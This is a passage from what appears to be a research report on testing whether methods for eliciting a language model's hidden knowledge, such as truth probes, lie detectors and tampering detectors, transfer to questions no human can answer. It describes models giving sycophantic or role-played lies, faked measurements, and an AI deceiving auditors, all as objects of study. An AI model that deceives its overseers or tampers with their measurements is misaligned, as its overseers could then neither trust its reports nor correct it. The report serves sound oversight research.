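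Franklin and Collins have each made concessions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin says that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical, that the artificial signal is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that physicists work hard to show it is adequate where there is doubt. He also accepts that no combination of his strategies guarantees a correct result. Collins, whom Boyd quotes in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), now calls such criteria "necessary" for establishing a new phenomenon, but not sufficient "where dispute runs deep". He denies ever arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. When the two wrote a chapter together in 2016, they still disagreed about historical method and the intentions of the people involved, but no longer about deep principles of knowledge.

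Franklin's defense of calibration therefore gives limited support to those who expect results on graded questions to transfer to questions no human can answer. People dispute whether graded questions are adequate stand-ins for those questions, so by Franklin's own account researchers need to argue that they are.

### Where theory shows how the imitation differs

LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, made the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015. Each detector has two long arms, and a passing wave changes the difference between their lengths. Physicists imitate a wave by pushing on a mirror at the end of an arm. Biwer, Barker and colleagues write in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) that a detector doesn't respond to a push exactly as it does to a real wave, but that the difference is well understood and matters only at high frequencies. Physicists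 have a theory of what a wave should do to the mirrors, so they can work out where the imitation is inaccurate without a real wave for comparison.

Before 2015, a small team sometimes inserted artificial signals into gravitational-wave data without telling the other physicists, who then had to decide whether they had found a wave. These *blind injections* resemble the planted coin flips in the SmartVault. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, writes that even these data were not decisive by themselves, because the analysis depended on assumptions that calculation could not prove. He adds that now that physicists accept the 2015 detection, they can judge later experiments by their results. Physicists still use artificial signals, and *Spotlight searches for continuous gravitational waves triggered on radiometer candidates* (2026) describes a search that recovered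 four of the five signals used to test it.

AI researchers can plant a fact in a model, but they have no comparable theory of how the model's processing of that fact differs from its processing of a truth no human knows. They therefore cannot calculate how closely the planted fact resembles such a truth.

### Instruments that correct their judges

Scientists have sometimes relied on human judgment to establish an instrument that later proved more reliable. In Boyd's account of historian and philosopher Hasok Chang's study of temperature, people first trusted thermoscopes, which show changes in temperature without a numbered scale, partly because they mostly agreed with what people could feel. Scientists then used thermoscopes to show where human sensation was unreliable. For example, if a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water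 feels like a different temperature to each hand, while a thermoscope gives one reading.

This is an encouraging precedent for training models on labels from people who know less than the models do. But in the thermoscope example, people could tell that sensation was the problem because the same temperature felt different to each hand. When labelers are wrong about a question no human can answer, their mistakes may not conflict with anything else they believe.

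Physicists have also calibrated new instruments using older ones. At the Large Hadron Collider, they began with top quark measurements from an earlier machine, the Tevatron, then refined the calibration with their own measurements as these improved. This resembles the proposal for each AI model to supervise a slightly stronger one. Boyd doubts that physicists would have trusted the process without the independent measurements at the start. Boyd also warns that predictions can agree with one another whatever the world is like, so agreement is not enough without some causal contact with what they describe. Consistency checks on a model's answers have the same limitation.

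### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they test a substance on rats to learn how it affects people. In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel called it the *extrapolator's circle*. A result in rats supports a conclusion about humans only if the two species are alike in the ways that matter. But to show that they are alike, researchers seem to need to know already how the substance affects humans, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

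One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott explains that this is unsatisfactory because the less researchers know about the two species, the fewer differences they will be aware of, and the easier the inference will be to justify.

Steel's alternative is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the animal, then compare animals and humans only at the steps where an important difference is likely. They may be able to skip an earlier step if any difference there would always show up at a later one.

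His main example is aflatoxins, poisonous substances produced by fungi. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. Population studies had linked them to cancer in humans, but the correlation could have had another cause, and deliberately exposing people to find out would have been unethical. Researchers therefore needed to know whether humans were more like rats or mice.

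The body processes aflatoxins in two main phases. The first is similar in rats, mice and humans, though even faster in mice. In the second, mice detoxify aflatoxins very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers who compared only the first phase would have missed this important difference. Researchers also found that a product of aflatoxin binds to DNA in rat liver cells, and that affected cells have unusually many mutations of a particular type. They saw the same type of mutation in human cells grown in a laboratory. They could therefore conclude that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, without following the whole process from exposure to cancer in a human being.

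Steel's method has limits. The human cells had more aflatoxin bound to their DNA than the rats did, which suggests that the effect in rats might be a lower bound for the effect in humans. Trott notes that this compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, and that a sceptic would also want results from rat cells in a dish. Trott also questions how widely the method works beyond this example, especially in the social sciences, where mechanisms are harder to identify and less stable.

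Deciding which steps to compare is also difficult, because researchers must already understand the process fairly well and will miss a difference at a step they don't know about. The aflatoxin researchers also had direct evidence from humans in the population studies. *Aflatoxin B1 chemical memo* (Arce-Villalobos and Jaikel-Víquez, 2025) reports that the most important aflatoxin is classified as a Group 1 carcinogen and has a strong association with human liver cancer. Steel's method reduces how much researchers need to know about the unknown case, but they still need some knowledge to start with.

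### Comparing stages in an elicitation method

The examples from physics and biology suggest a common standard. A known case supports a conclusion about an unknown one to the extent that there is reason to think they share the relevant mechanism. That reason must come from something other than success in the known case, and it must not require knowing the answer to the unknown one.

Trott thinks that many problems in research on language models are problems of extrapolation, but does not discuss eliciting hidden knowledge. Applying Steel's method to that task is this report's own suggestion, and the stages below are only a rough guess at how a model reaches an answer.

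Suppose a reporter correctly says that a well-studied drug is harmful, although its labelers thought the drug was safe. Researchers want to know whether it would also report the danger in the earlier example, where a model knows that combining two common drugs causes kidney damage and no clinician suspects it.

| Stage | Well-studied drug | Two drugs taken together | Is an important difference likely? |
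|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns the fact | From papers that state it | By inference from patient records | Yes |
| The question activates that knowledge | The papers use words like "harmful" | The knowledge may have no link to such words | Yes |
| The reporter selects what to report | The model's view matches expert opinion | The model's view contradicts expert opinion | Yes |
| The reporter puts it into words | "Harmful" or "safe" | "Harmful" or "safe" | Probably not |

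The third stage matters most for honesty because it is where a direct translator differs from an expert simulator. Researchers might alter the model's internal representation of expert opinion and see whether the reporter's answer changes. If the answer about the well-studied drug depended on that representation, getting it right would be little reason to trust the answer about the two drugs. This comparison requires evidence from inside the model, but not the correct answer about the two drugs.

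Steel's shortcut of checking a later stage would not help, because the last stage looks the same whichever reporter produced the answer. Choosing a known case that is more like the unknown one would help. The experimenter could plant a fact that the model has to infer from raw data and that experts confidently get wrong. That case would match the two-drug question at the first and third stages much better than the well-studied drug does, just as rats were a better match for humans than mice were.

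AI researchers can ask the same model questions with known answers and questions no human can answer, as often as they like, and record its internal activity each time. Toxicologists lack this advantage because they cannot ethically give people aflatoxin to observe its effects. But a single network may process different questions in different ways, and researchers understand those processes much less well than biochemists understand how the liver breaks down a poison.

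Using a method can also change the system it is meant to work on. Steel cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year. At first, almost everyone benefited. But landowners had to harvest quickly enough to plant again, so they rented machines instead of hiring workers, and poorer villagers lost wages. Similarly, if developers train a model to get good scores from a reporter, the model may represent facts differently afterward. They would have to repeat the comparison on the trained model, because the earlier comparison might no longer apply.

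## Whether results carry over from one graded gap to another

Researchers can measure whether a method carries over from one graded gap to another by developing it on one gap and then trying it on a different one, whose answers they have kept out of the process. The new gap stands in for knowledge no human holds, where nobody can measure whether the method works.

How much this shows depends on how different the two gaps are. Carrying over from easy sums to slightly harder sums is a weak test of a method. Experimenters have therefore looked for larger differences, and several designs from 2023 and early 2024 are still in use.

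### From easy questions to hard ones

People can label easy questions reliably, so one natural test is to train a model on those and grade it on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this mainly with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, using science, mathematics and trivia questions. They compared its performance on hard questions after easy training, after hard training and with no training:

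**(trained on easy − untrained) ÷ (trained on hard − untrained)**

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones. Easy training has provided 80% of the gain from hard training. In the actual experiments the figure was usually between 70% and 100%, even when the training consisted of about ten worked examples in the prompt. Trivially simple examples in the same format gave different results, so the worked examples did more than show the model what format to use. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has.

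The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade questions provided 74% of the benefit, and training on third-grade questions provided 57%. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, which almost no amount of human effort could label reliably. They also could not check whether Llama 2 had already seen the test questions during pretraining.

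A later study found much weaker transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question. They used a formula from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question:

**P(correct answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

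In one study, researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The more a test group differed in difficulty from the training group, the less the models improved, and some ended up worse than before training. On one broad exam benchmark, training on the easiest group helped with the next-easiest groups but not with the harder half of the questions.

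Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated transfer because human ratings of difficulty barely match which questions are difficult for models. Questions that people call hard may include many that are easy for a model. But the questions that are hard for people and easy for a model matter most here, since labelers get them wrong and the model may know the answers. If a question is hard for the model too, a poor result may only show that it doesn't know the answer. The two studies are therefore compatible if training on easy questions gets a model to report what it knows but teaches it little that is new. The studies also trained their models differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

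### From truthful contexts to untruthful ones

A harder test is whether a method still finds the correct answer when the model has learned to give a different one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 quirky models. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when "Bob" does. The errors include accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high and placing a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

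The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best type of probe averaged 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores.

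That average combines very different results across datasets. The same type of probe recovered 92% on the hemisphere questions, 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. Someone who had tested it only on the hemisphere questions would have greatly overestimated how well it would do on the science questions.

Results also depended on which layer the probe read. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked whatever the model was about to say, including Bob's errors. Both kinds could do equally well on Alice's questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in early layers. Probes trained on the simplest factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated versions, however, probes on layers 4 to 10 ranked true and false statements almost completely backwards,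 and the problem disappeared only in the middle layers.

The quirky models also provide evidence about unsupervised methods. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a feature that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Because CCS needs no labels, it can be trained on hard questions, which should have been an advantage, but here it made the method worse.

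However, CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers, and its performance on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to its performance on Bob's hard ones. A researcher without Bob's answer key would therefore have had some warning of a bad result. Mallen and colleagues also built a detector trained only on the model's activations on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.94. Such a detector can warn people that a model may not be answering truthfully, though it can't supply the right answer.

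These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The models had learned the truth before the researchers fine-tuned them to contradict it, and a name in the prompt always signalled when to do so. Mallen and colleagues point out that they could not have run the experiment on questions that human experts struggle with, because they would have had no known answers to grade against.

### From trusted measurements to faked ones

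In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether success carries over between tasks that share a structure. One of their datasets is a version of the SmartVault, the imaginary building that guards a diamond. Each example is a short program in which a protector and a robber alter a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the greatest shine of any item in the list, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the list's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

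In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In some of the untrusted ones, the diamond is gone but the program fakes all three measurements. The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements, then try to turn it into a detector that distinguishes examples where the diamond is present from those where the measurements are faked, without using labels that show which untrusted examples involve tampering.

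They tried four techniques on this dataset and three others. One technique uses cases where the measurements disagree, such as a list that shines like a diamond but is too soft. Disagreement suggests something like tampering, so a probe that learns to recognize these cases may also recognize those where the tampering succeeded completely.

| Dataset | Techniques that beat simple baselines |
|---|---|
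| Programs with a diamond in a list | All four |
| Stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors | Three |
| Texts with a list of conditions, each of which triggers edits if the text meets it | Two |
| Programs that pass their tests but may be wrong | None |

The results on the diamonds alone would make all four techniques look promising. But Roger and colleagues consider the diamonds their least realistic dataset and the programming task the closest to a problem developers will soon face. On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance, because a feature correlated with success in those examples was correlated with tampering in the others.

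The failure on the programming task is hard to interpret because the model may have had little knowledge for the technique to elicit. It was poor at predicting whether programs would pass their tests, and it did badly at judging whether they were correct even after training on the right answers.

### When another feature is more prominent than the truth

Some of the clearest failures come from experiments that change only one part of a task. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, started with a task on which CCS did well, judging whether film reviews were positive. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On average, CCS and two other unsupervised methods then classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the probes had learned to detect which word had been added.

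The CCS loss does nothing to prevent this. Let *h* be any yes-or-no feature of a question, worth 1 or 0, such as whether the prompt ends in "Banana". Suppose a probe outputs *h* for the version of the question answered "yes" and 1 − *h* for the version answered "no". The two parts of the loss are then

**consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0**

**confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0**

The probe has a perfect loss whatever *h* represents. Which feature CCS actually finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

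Opinions are more of a problem than random words, which are easy to spot and remove. When the researchers added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, the unsupervised methods tracked her opinion rather than the review. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice answering questions correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted that she would get the next company question wrong, although they differed from the others only in their random starting points. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly still gave the correct answer.

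The activations still contained the correct answer, since a probe trained on correct labels worked well in every experiment. Farquhar and colleagues predict that future unsupervised methods will have similar problems, because a powerful model can simulate many people's beliefs, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as its own. They acknowledge that their probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs themselves. For example, when the prompt states her opinion, a probe could do equally well by checking whether two words match.

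### More realistic distractions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the standard test sets may have made these methods look better than they are by leaving out the features most likely to confuse them. They tested unsupervised methods, methods trained on easy questions, and combinations of the two, using versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

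In one experiment, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most prominent of these features to the model.

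Another experiment used public figures' statements that a fact-checking website had rated. Each statement had a label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about it, and nearly every method still tracked it more closely than truth when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many directions along which the model's activations varied. These ensembles were one of two possible improvements identified in the paper, but they did not work reliably on the other tests.

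Nobody had planted political leaning in those statements, so this failure is more worrying than the one with "Banana" and "Shed". Something similar could easily happen with knowledge no human holds, because when a model has reached a conclusion that contradicts the experts, the experts' view may well be more prominent than the truth.

### Rare cases and questions without an answer

A safety monitor will usually see far more harmless behavior than harmful behavior, but the usual test sets contain about as many true statements as false ones. Canavan and colleagues studied the effect of this imbalance using sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 AUROC. A probe trained only on easy statements comparing numbers scored 0.87 with the larger model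 and 0.67 with the smaller one. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it was not trained on the unbalanced data.

The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the value judgments. They measured this by how much of the variation in a method's scores came from within the mathematics questions:

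**relative confidence = ½ × variance of mathematics scores ÷ variance of all scores**

Relative confidence is 50% if a method's scores have the same distribution on both kinds of question, and it approaches 100% as the scores for value judgments cluster around the average mathematics score. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60% relative confidence, so their scores were about as confident on questions with no determinate answer as on questions with one. The test is rather artificial, and some methods separated the two datasets instead of evaluating the claims.

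Overconfidence of this kind would be especially harmful on questions no human can answer. Some of those questions will also be beyond the model, and a few may make no sense. People could not tell from the answers which questions these were, so they would need a method that identifies them.

### Silent failure

In all these experiments, researchers had the answers, which is how they noticed that a method had failed. People would normally use an unsupervised method because they don't have the answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. An inadequate method could keep producing confident labels, and nobody would learn that they were wrong until there was a catastrophe.

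Canavan and colleagues apply this warning to their own benchmarks. A method could do well on all of them and still fail on a real task because of a problem nobody had foreseen. Their tests also rely on known answers, as any graded test must. They had to know that models defer to professors before they could test for it, so the tests cover only distractions that people have already thought of.

They also used the answers to set up the methods. They decided which side of an unsupervised probe meant "true" by checking which choice scored better, as in the original tests of CCS. For the probes, they used the layer where CCS had worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. Without an answer key, someone using these methods would have to make these choices another way and might choose badly.

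### Lie detectors in 2026

Some probes are meant to detect when a model says something it represents as false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports how well such probes on Llama 3.3 70B transfer between kinds of truth and lying. Probes trained on any of five basic kinds worked well on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, or lies in a setting where the expectation of honesty is inverted. A probe trained on the inverted setting scored only about 0.28 on the basic kinds.

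A probe trained on every kind of example at once did well on all of them. So the model did have a general feature for truth, but a probe trained on only one kind could miss it. This is hopeful, although the method requires correct labels for every kind of question the probe has to handle, and nobody could provide those labels for knowledge no human holds.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a wizard. Their dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models. Sturgeon and colleagues had found that ordinary role-play barely changes what a model represents as true, but they had written the false statements themselves. Here the models produced the falsehoods.

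At first, every true answer came from a model given the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, and every false one from a model told to play a character. Most of the probes seemed to work, but they could have succeeded just by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same character instruction, and several probes then did worse than chance.

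They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. All the earlier probes scored below chance here except one, which had ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

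| How the researchers trained the probe | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Truth conflicts with obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false factual statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Many pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe, including examples where truth breaks an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

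The first column would have given little reason to prefer one earlier probe to another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why testing on more of the same data doesn't help. If, in a probe's training data, the truth always matches the answer the model has been told to give, the probe could be tracking either. Researchers need cases where the two differ to tell which one it tracks. The paper also finds that a probe can fail while the truth remains readable in the model's activations, so a failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge is absent.

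The answer key may sometimes be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) gives evidence that models trained to lie for these tests may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. A lie detector could then be right and still receive a low score.

### Training under weak judges and asking for a better one

All the methods so far try to find the truth in a model whose training was imperfect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead changes the training. Each training example comes with a description of how reliable its judge is, and when the model is used, it receives a description of a better judge than any it trained under. This addresses the transfer problem directly, because the model has to generalize from weaker oversight to stronger oversight.

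In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, decides whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem is correct. Each judge has a suggestibility score for how much it rewards the model for agreeing with a wrong answer. Training used scores from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test used a score of 0. When the user is wrong, the basic rewards are:

| The model's reply | Judge at 0 (test only) | Judge at 0.5 (strictest in training) | Judge at 1.5 (most suggestible) |
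|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Correct" | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With the strict description, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average. The rate was 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions and about the same for one trained with shuffled descriptions. But results varied widely across the nine training runs. The method worked in six, and the model stayed sycophantic in the other three.

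The test went only modestly beyond training, moving the description from 0.5 to 0, which is half the width of the training range. More importantly, judges scoring below 1 already gave the honest reply a higher reward, so the model only had to continue a behavior it had practiced, under a slightly stricter description. It never had to work out what a better judge would want when all its training judges were wrong. The task also required it to recognize correct one-digit sums, which is quite different from knowing something no human knows.

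In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on political writing with four labels, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then prompted for unbiased writing. Another AI model rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any training on slanted text, so the method offset only part of the loss in even-handedness. "Unbiased" also arguably falls between the training labels rather than beyond them.

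A stronger test would use judges who all make the same mistake, describe a judge who wouldn't make it, and check whether the model corrects the mistake. The experimenter could still grade the result, and the test would be closer to the case where every human is wrong.

### How much a success or a failure supports

In these experiments, a failure carries more weight than a success. One failure in a well-designed experiment is enough to refute the claim that a method finds the truth whenever the model knows it. CCS failed when the prompt contained a prominent opinion, so people should not rely on it where such opinions are present, even if it succeeds on film reviews without them.

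This example uses invented numbers to show how large the difference can be. In it, a method is either *general*, passing any test 98% of the time, or *fragile*, passing 90% of easy tests and 20% of hard ones, and the results are independent.

| Result | Effect on the odds that the method is general |
|---|---|
| Passes one easy test | Multiplies them by 1.09 |
| Passes twelve easy tests | Multiplies them by 2.8 |
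| Passes one hard test | Multiplies them by 4.9 |
| Fails one hard test | Divides them by 40 |

Passing one hard test is better evidence that a method is general than passing twelve easy ones, and failing a hard test counts for more than either kind of pass. Researchers checking for generality should therefore test the method on the gap where they most expect it to fail.

A failure is this strong as evidence only under three conditions. The model must know the answer, which was doubtful in the programming task of Roger and colleagues. The answer key must reflect what the model represents. And the researchers must know which feature caused the failure, which is easier if they change only one thing at a time. Under these conditions, the result may extend even to knowledge no human holds, because people can often tell that a feature is present without knowing the answer. For example, they could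 see that experts hold a strong opinion about a drug without knowing whether the opinion is right.

It is much harder to extend a success. Suppose a method has passed tests on *n* gaps drawn at random from some population and has never failed. With 95% confidence, the share of that population on which it would fail is at most

**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For twelve gaps the limit is 22%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 gaps. Actual gaps are less informative, since experimenters reuse the same models and datasets and don't choose gaps at random. Even a perfect record on thousands of gaps would support a conclusion only about the population they came from, in which every question has an answer key. To extend that conclusion to questions without an answer key, researchers would need independent reasons to think the method works the same way on them, as scientists do when they extrapolate from rats to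 people.

Researchers need not abandon a method because it fails. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues fixes a weakness that earlier probes shared. Mallen and colleagues also note that an imperfect method can still be useful if its mistakes differ from those of other sources, because people could then use disagreements to decide where to look more closely.

Repairs make later successes harder to interpret. The new probe's perfect scores on the three conflict datasets are weak evidence because the researchers had designed its training data to remove those conflicts. Its score of 0.976 on the role-playing models is stronger evidence because its training included no such characters. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect that other confusing features remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4, one of the other models they tested, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect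 on all three conflict datasets but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction.

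## Questions graded by records, games, later events and proof checkers

In most of the transfer experiments, the answers came from someone who understood them. Records, game results, later events and proof checkers can grade answers that no person could have judged when the model gave them, so tests graded this way come closer to measuring how models report knowledge no human holds.

### Records of things people judge badly

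In the blog experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a model had to pick which of two posts was written by a man. The correct answers came from the bloggers' descriptions of themselves. Five experienced readers hired to make the same judgment were right only 60% of the time.

The researchers' method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. To measure this, it hides one label, shows the model the other examples with their labels, and records how probable the model finds the hidden one. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. A set in which every label is the same could also score well, so the method subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labels that make each of two posts the likelier one to be by a man:

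**score = α × sum of log P(label | all other labels) − number of contradictions**

The constant α sets the weight of the first part.

There are too many possible sets of labels to check, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves the set gradually. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. This lets the search abandon a bad set of labels early on. In one test, starting from labels that were all wrong lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

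The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. On the blog posts, this worked almost as well as fine-tuning on the correct answers.

| Source of the training labels | Accuracy on new pairs of posts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a commercial chat model | 77.0% |
| ICM | 79.7% |
| The bloggers' own descriptions | 80.5% |

If ICM had found what a typical reader would guess, the model would have scored about 60%. But if each reader is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 17 readers is right about 80% of the time. A model could therefore have matched ICM's score just by imitating a crowd. Real readers share stereotypes, so a real crowd would probably do worse, but the experiment does not show how much worse. Researchers could find out by having many people read each pair and grading the method only on the pairs that most of them get wrong.

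The model may also have read some of these blogs and their authors' profiles during pretraining. The researchers could not inspect its training text. They give several reasons to think leakage was not a serious problem, but most of those reasons apply to their other tasks.

They also used a version of ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. No record establishes which of two chat replies is better, so they graded the assistant with a reward model, a model that scores replies. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and coding. This result is useful in practice, but if either assistant was better in a way the reward model could not detect, the scores would not show it.

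### Games and the AlphaGo Zero objection

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra judged AlphaGo Zero, the superhuman Go program, a poor subject for this research. The program probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognize as good. But a computer can tell who won, and enough training on wins and losses can bring out the program's full ability. Cotra preferred tasks like medical advice, which have no such signal, so it is unclear how to get a model to use everything it knows.

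This is a good reason if the aim is for the program to play well. But training on wins rewards only good moves, not helping a person understand them, so a program can play at full strength while most of what it has learned remains unavailable to people.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract some of that knowledge. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one it rejected, and looked for the simplest direction that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

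**minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t**

Here *z⁺* and *z⁻* are the network's activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, pushes most of them to zero. The constraints come from AlphaZero's preferences, so nobody has to label positions. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post about the study, connects it to Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should keep working on superhuman systems.

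Many of the directions were useless or already familiar to people. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on the others. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions. To remove the familiar ones, they kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than on human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

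Finally, they tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

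Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the opposing king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and gain an advantage. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

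The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They note that the players may only have learned to look for strange moves, but think this is less likely because the players are so experienced. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help to show whether the players learned more than that.

Still, the result answers part of Cotra's objection. Training on the win signal had already made AlphaZero superhuman, and the researchers still had something left to elicit. Cotra suggests a similar project in an appendix to the post, with professional Go players using interpretability tools on AlphaGo Zero to learn new ideas. Analysts might later use the same tools to check whether a stock-picking model was really trying to pick the best stocks.

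The study graded the players by whether they chose AlphaZero's move, so its answer key was the program's own view. A test of honest reporting needs this kind of key, because a report is honest when it matches what the model believes. Researchers can infer AlphaZero's view from its moves because its training gave it no reason to play anything but its best move. They can't infer a language model's view from its text in the same way, since the text may imitate someone else.

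AlphaZero was never trained to predict people, so researchers were unlikely to find a human simulator by mistake. A harder test would use a model that has learned both what is good and what people think is good. For example, researchers could train a language model on self-play and human commentary, then ask it about positions where grandmasters reliably choose the wrong move.

Probes based on human concepts might not work well even then. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. A probe may therefore find a human concept that has little to do with why the model chose its move.

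### Forecasts

When a model predicts an event, nobody knows the outcome yet, but people may know it a year later. An expert simulator would report the odds experts would give, while a direct translator would report the model's own odds.

Imagine that experts give each of 20 drug trials a 50% chance of success, while a reporter gives each one 80%. If 16 succeed, the results favor the reporter's probabilities over the experts' by

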